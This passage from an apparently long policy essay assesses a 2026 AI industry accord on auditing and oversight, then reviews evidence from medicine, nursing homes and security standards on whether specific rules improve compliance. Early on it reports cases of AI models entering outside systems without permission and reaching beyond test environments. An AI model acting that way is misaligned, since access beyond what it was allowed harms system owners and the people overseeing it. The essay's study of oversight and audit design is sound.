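| "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

In early February, a journalist could learn whether most of these things had happened by asking five questions, but would learn almost nothing about their quality. A team of two and a team of 200 would both meet the December deadline. The board committee's date is only an aim, so a company could miss it without strictly breaking its word.

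The accord comes closer to a testable commitment when it says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. "Unintended" is open to some interpretation, but a model breaking into another company's server during a test would be a fairly clear failure. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases of its Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor with access to incident records could compare the number of new cases from one year to the next, but the comparison would be meaningful only if the company looked for incidents equally hard in both years.

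The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, can call meetings and publish dates, as it did in December. Laws unrelated to the accord still apply to the companies. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in that relies on California's computer fraud law.

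A public promise can also have some legal force, because US consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims. But proving deception requires showing that the claim was false. That would be straightforward if a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, but much harder if it claimed to have the "robust" controls that the accord asks for.

### What the auditors object to, and the case for a loose start

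Desai argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties to the developer, and independent review of their work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor asks for rules for the profession, partly to stop auditors who don't do the work properly from undercutting those who do.

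Both critics have a financial interest. Stricter rules about who may do this work would probably send Schellman, Desai's firm, more customers and keep out cheaper rivals. Desai's article discloses that Schellman offers these services, and the other title shows its author's trade. Readers can still easily check their specific point by searching the one-page accord for a definition of "independent".

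Wheeler (2026) makes a related objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. As a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, he may be more inclined than most people to favour regulation, but he would not profit from a larger audit market.

The signatories' main defence is that the accord is only a first step. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it "a start". The text allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Some people close to the administration seem to be in no hurry to do so. Basu writes that David Sacks, an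 adviser to Trump, treated the accord as if it had finished the job, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

There are also practical arguments for keeping the wording loose. Trump said it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are complex. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI. If so, detailed rules from the same period might be at least as outdated, which is a familiar argument for broad standards over fixed rules in a fast-changing field. A loose text may also have been the only kind that six competitors would sign within days of one another's security incidents.

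These arguments are fairly good reasons not to fix a catch rate or a list of tests in September 2026, but much weaker reasons to leave "independent" undefined. Accountants and security assessors agreed long ago that people should not audit their own work, and new models will not make that rule outdated. The accord could have included an existing definition in one sentence and left the technical thresholds for later.

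Nobody can yet judge whether the companies are complying with the accord, because the first deadlines fall at the end of December. The 2023 commitments suggest that outsiders will need public evidence to do so. Two years after the first companies signed those commitments, researchers could find no public evidence about the security of model weights at 11 of the 16 companies, so they could not tell whether it was good or bad. The new accord does give auditors inside access, but in Mascellino's description, they report to a committee of each company's own board. If the committees keep the auditors' findings and criteria private, researchers assessing compliance will again have to rely on company websites.

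## Does more specific wording lead to better practice?

A company could give every AI control an owner, a deadline and a pass mark without changing much about how its staff behave. Hardly anyone has studied whether more specific wording changes what AI companies do. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, nursing homes and computer security, and some of it dates from the 1990s, so its relevance depends on how similar each setting is to a company that runs an AI model.

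### Vague advice and Dutch doctors

*Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) examines which kinds of advice doctors follow. It uses guidelines from the Dutch college of general practitioners on common problems such as sore throats, ear infections and high blood pressure. Four of the researchers read 47 recommendations and judged whether each was vague, controversial or based on research, among other things. For three months, 61 doctors filled in a form after every relevant consultation, which gave the researchers 12,880 decisions to compare with the recommendations.

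| Feature of the recommendation | Followed when it had the feature | Followed when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague and non-specific | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Required a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

Doctors followed vague recommendations much less often than specific ones, but rewriting the vague ones might not have closed the gap. A committee may write vaguely because its members disagree or the evidence is thin, and doctors may ignore the advice for the same reasons. However, Grol and colleagues found that vagueness, controversy and disruption to routine had mainly independent effects, although together the three explained only 17% of the variation in compliance.

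All 12,880 decisions also concern the same 47 recommendations, so a few unpopular ones in the vague group could have lowered its rate considerably. The four judges agreed only moderately about which recommendations had which features (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). Someone also had to judge whether each doctor had followed a vague recommendation, which is hard for the same reason that auditing a vague control is hard. Grol and colleagues say that only controlled trials could establish cause and effect.

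Shekelle and colleagues compared specific and vague guidelines in a trial that used written descriptions of patients with low back pain. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that doctors who received the specific guidelines ordered more of the appropriate tests and fewer of the inappropriate ones than doctors who received the vague guidelines, so the specific wording did not simply make them order more of everything. But the doctors were responding to written cases, without the time pressure of a real clinic. The same review found no other comparison of different ways to word a recommendation.

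Some later research also suggests that more specific wording helps, but it measures attitudes. *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?* found that therapists were more willing to follow advice that stated what to do, for whom and why than advice that stated only what to do. The paper also describes a trial with 84 users of mental health services, in which making an English schizophrenia guideline more readable improved their attitudes to it and their intention to act on it. People often fail to do what they intend, so these results are weaker evidence than a record of what doctors did.

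Michie and Johnston (2004), in *Changing clinical behaviour by making guidelines specific*, are more confident than this evidence justifies. They argue that guidelines should specify who should do what, when, where and how, and they call rewriting the simplest and most cost-effective way to get people to follow them. But they point out that an overview of 41 systematic reviews contained no study that had tried changing the wording.

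A more certain benefit of specific wording is that writing it can reveal missing details. When the researchers turned the schizophrenia guideline's main recommendations into instructions, they couldn't tell whether staff should encourage day hospital treatment or merely offer it, or whether one type of medication was for everyone with the illness. Writing out the travel company's shutdown control also revealed which other people the engineer depended on.

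Wording is also only one way to influence behaviour. Michie and Johnston describe an experiment in which a sticker on the charts of women over 50 increased referrals for breast screening. In another, doctors ordered 20% fewer X-rays when each set of results came with a sticker restating the guidelines. The chatbot company could copy this cheaply by showing analysts its rule on suspensions beside each alert.

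These results probably apply best to people like that analyst, who, like a doctor, makes many similar decisions alone. They fit Kaplow's argument that people comply more readily when they can easily find out what the law requires. The results apply less well to a company deciding whether to delay a profitable model, because the obstacle there may be money, which a clearer instruction won't remove.

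Staff do at least ask for more detail. In *Reversing the pipeline?*, English local government staff complained that national health guidance described outcomes when they wanted to know which activities would produce them. A patient representative quoted in *Barriers and facilitators for the implementation of medication safety recommendations* couldn't tell whether a task belonged to the pharmacist or the prescriber.

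Experts can want detailed guidance and still resent having to follow it rigidly. One Australian surgeon in *User perceptions of surgical antimicrobial prophylaxis guidelines in orthopaedic surgery* said the guidelines needed to be more specific, but objected to "just following a flow chart" with complex patients. Detail that fits the usual case can be wrong for an unusual one, so a control for experienced staff should allow them to depart from it as long as they record why.

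### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

Evidence from nursing homes challenges the case for detailed controls. In 1987, Australia introduced 31 broad standards for them, such as "The dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff." Most American inspectors had to check more than a thousand federal and state rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, expected Australian inspectors to apply their standards inconsistently, but found that they were more consistent than the American inspectors.

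In 50 Australian homes, an experienced independent rater inspected at the same time as the government's team, and the two sides didn't discuss the standards until both had rated them. They rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. Their total scores for each home had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

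American researchers had sent two teams to the same homes and compared the faults they cited:

| American study | Gap between the visits | Agreement on faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8% of the faults |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | One day | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first team had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | None | Both teams cited 58% of the faults |

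Braithwaite and Braithwaite observed 103 inspections in the two countries and concluded that the American inspectors had too many rules to keep in mind. Inspectors forgot some rules completely. One estimated that inspectors used 10% of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. Nurses tended to find faults with the nursing and pharmacists with the drugs. Many inspectors first decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite, so the same problem could produce one citation, three or none. The team leader then marked the remaining rules as met, often without reading them.

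An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards one at a time. For each standard, it had to list the evidence it had seen for and against the home, and collect more if it didn't have enough. The American inspectors had more discretion because they could choose which rules to use, even though detailed rules are supposed to limit discretion.

The percentages from the two countries are not directly comparable because the Australian figures count every rating, including those where both sides found nothing wrong, while the American figures count only faults. Suppose two American teams each cite 20 of 1,000 rules, and five of those citations match. The teams share only 14% of the faults that either team cited (5 of 35), but they agree on 97% of the rules (970 of 1,000).

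Australia's lead looks smaller when its agreement rate is roughly converted into the share of faults that both sides found. Homes in the reliability study met 18 of the 31 standards on average, leaving 13 faults. If 88% agreement is typical, the two sides would differ on about four standards. They might then share 11 of the 15 faults that either side found, or 73%. That is far above 8% but closer to the 58% from New York and Massachusetts, where, as in Australia, both teams were in the home at the same time.

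Broad standards can also hide disagreement. If one inspector fails a home on dignity because staff leave bathroom doors open, and another fails it because staff shout at residents, the two count as agreeing. Under the American system, the inspectors would probably have cited different rules.

Australia had also worked hard to build a shared understanding of its standards. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them, and 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Even so, Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that there were serious inconsistencies between states. Two AI auditors with different training would probably agree less often about "adequate oversight" than two Australian nurses did about dignity.

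Overload seems more likely to carry over to AI. Collections of AI guidance contain hundreds or thousands of recommendations, and auditors have limited time. An auditor with 100 hours could spend six minutes on each of 1,000 rules or five hours on each of 20.

The nursing-home comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of rules from the effect of their precision, since the American rules were both greater in number and narrower. A company could have only 20 controls and still define clearly what meets or fails each one. An American pilot study offers some support for short lists, since pairs of nursing-home professionals who rated the quality of care on just 11 criteria reached a reliability of 0.78.

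A short list may help the people doing the work, too. One family doctor interviewed for *The development of a guideline implementability tool (GUIDE-IT)* found guidelines with 30 recommendations overwhelming and wanted the five most important ones. A short list leaves things out, but a company can reduce this problem by using software for simple, repetitive checks, such as whether every alert received a decision within 24 hours. Software can check hundreds of rules without becoming less reliable, so the short list is mainly for controls that need human judgement.

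Broad standards also let auditors draw on what people say about their own experience, which is hard to do with a list of numbers. Two Australian teams might never agree on what good food is, but they could agree on whether residents liked their food, because the teams asked them. Similarly, an auditor of the travel insurer described earlier could check when claims handlers opened each file, and also ask ten of them when they last overruled the model and what happened next. If none of them can remember doing so, a perfect record of opened files is much less reassuring.

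### Following a standard to the letter

A clear rule can still be a bad idea. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for security problems that an organisation could have while complying fully with a standard. They went line by line through three American security standards, for tax records, card payments and the electricity grid, and logged 148 concerns. Researchers later adapted their method for the audit of NIST's AI framework described earlier.

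Four experts who had worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these concerns, a sample weighted towards the more serious ones. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought ten plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use such standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST says nobody meant compliance programmes to work that way.

Some of the faulty rules were quite specific. The tax standard required people to change their passwords at set intervals, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. It also required staff to check every third item of electronic storage to confirm that its tax data had been destroyed, so a disc with a few files counted as much as a drive with millions. Some extra checks in the card-payment standard applied only to companies with automated monitoring, so a company that feared failing them could avoid them by not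 having the monitoring.

Across the three standards, Stevens and colleagues attributed 76 concerns to missing instructions or details and 24 to ambiguous wording, together about two thirds of the total. The card-payment standard, for example, didn't specify how soon a company had to fix weaknesses that testers found, or who had to fix them. This supports the case for more specific wording. But the group with missing details also includes some instructions that were clear but inadequate, such as the rule about every third item, so two thirds is probably too high an estimate of the harm from vagueness.

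The study is closer to AI governance than the medical research is, because AI controls borrow heavily from security standards. But it doesn't compare organisations that follow detailed standards with those that follow loose ones or none, so it can't show that detail made anyone less secure. Many organisations also do more than a standard requires. For example, New York City's cyber agency had a board that reviewed every request to change its systems, which dealt with several of the concerns.

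A bad rule may be easier to correct when it is specific, because people can point to the exact fault. The body behind the card-payment standard accepted one of Stevens and colleagues' changes for its next version. They also contacted the tax agency nine times in three months but got only automated replies. They found that none of the three standards had a clear channel for reporting such problems.

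This matters more for AI, where a test or a time limit can go out of date within months. Each detailed control should therefore have a review date and a named person who receives complaints about it. Stevens and colleagues also suggest a third verdict, between compliant and non-compliant, for an organisation that can't yet meet a requirement. The organisation would not be punished, but the record would show that it needed further precautions. A company whose old model can't produce proper logs could then admit this without being fined, rather than pretend that logging was "not feasible" and so could be omitted.

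### Playing to the measure

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it to control the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly to mean that a measure becomes less informative once it is a target. For example, under one kind of American nursing home protocol, inspectors would count how many residents took part in activities. Braithwaite and Braithwaite warn that managers respond to such counts by wheeling in sleeping residents, which raises the number and spoils the activity for everyone else.

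Misuse monitoring has the same weakness. Suppose a regulator tests the chatbot company's detector every year with the same 300 planted cases. In the first year, the detector catches 270. The engineers study the 30 misses and adjust the detector, and the next year it catches 294. The catch rate has risen from 90% to 98%, but real misuse will differ from the planted cases. On 300 new cases, the improved detector might still catch only 272.

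The tester can deal with much of this by using new cases each time and keeping them secret until the test is over. Results from different years then become harder to compare, since a lower score might only mean that the new cases are harder. If the company keeps a copy of last year's detector, the tester can run both versions on the new cases. If the old version catches 268 and the new one catches 272, the company has made little progress, whatever the previous year's score was.

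Organisations can also game the timing of audits. A card-payment assessor told Stevens and colleagues that organisations often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to them full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Target, the retailer, passed its card-payment audit in September 2013 and had a large data breach that November. Last-minute clean-ups are much less useful when the auditor picks random days from the whole year without announcing them.

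A related criticism is that audits turn into paperwork. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, described many audits as "rituals of verification". In his account, auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own systems of control instead of its work, and organisations arrange their work so that it leaves the right records. An American nursing-home manager said, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." AI audits are open to this criticism when they consist mainly of checking documents, as with the audit steps for agents' security boundaries that don't include trying to make an agent cross one.

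Braithwaite and Braithwaite think vague standards offer some protection here, because managers who don't know what evidence inspectors will look for have to concentrate on the residents. That is plausible when inspectors walk through the building and talk to residents, but much less so when a company writes "appropriate oversight" into its own policy and then sends an auditor meeting minutes.

A better protection is to pair each measure of procedure with a measure of results. The chatbot company could list the misuse cases reported by outsiders (victims, banks, the police or researchers) and check how many its detector had already flagged. If the detector had flagged only six of 20 cases reported in a quarter, the monitoring has a serious gap, even if analysts opened every alert on time. The company could improve this figure dishonestly by making misuse harder to report, so an auditor should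 also submit a few test reports and see what happens to them.

Penalties also affect how people treat a measure. The expert on the electricity standard told Stevens and colleagues that companies could be fined for weaknesses they had found and reported themselves, which he thought discouraged them from looking. Stevens and colleagues suggest limited protection from penalties for organisations that report problems or do more than the minimum. For an AI company, this might mean no fine for a missed deadline that it discovers, reports and fixes within a month. The protection would need limits, because otherwise a company could report the same late alerts every quarter instead of hiring a weekend analyst to prevent them.

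### Detail for the doer and detail for the checker

The medical and nursing-home results are consistent because the Dutch doctors had to act on the advice, while the nursing-home inspectors had to judge somebody else's work. An analyst deciding whether a strange request is an attack can use a lot of detail, including examples, exceptions and a number to call. An auditor needs a clear boundary and good records, and each additional requirement leaves less time for the others.

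Michie and Johnston note that precise wording can serve both purposes, since it makes people more likely to act and also makes it possible to assess whether they did. That works for a single sentence such as "the duty analyst opens every alert within 24 hours". It works less well for a whole manual. For misuse monitoring, the company could keep two documents:

| | Analysts' handbook | Audited controls |
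| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 40 pages | One page |
| Typical content | Twelve examples of requests for fake login pages, with the right response to each | "An analyst opens every alert within 24 hours and records a decision." |
| Who can change it | The head of trust and safety, on any day | The company and its customer, by agreement |
| Departures from it | Allowed, with a written reason | Reported as exceptions |
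| How to tell whether it is good | Analysts make fewer mistakes on planted cases | Two auditors reach the same verdict on the same records |

The separation only works if auditors respect it. If they check the handbook line by line, the company has a reason to cut it down to the advice it can prove it follows, and the analysts lose their examples. Stevens and colleagues similarly recommend moving optional advice out of the mandatory text of security standards and into a separate document.

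Auditors also need some freedom to look beyond what a control specifies. When New York State tested new protocols for nursing-home inspections in the 1980s, one protocol required inspectors to judge from a patient's chart whether a pressure sore was improving. One inspector watched the care itself and found that it was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators recorded this as a departure from the protocol. The chatbot company's auditor needs the same freedom to report an analyst who dismisses every alert within seconds, even though the 24-hour control permits this. The audit report should list such observations separately from the verdict, so that the auditor can warn the customer without holding the company to a rule it never agreed to.
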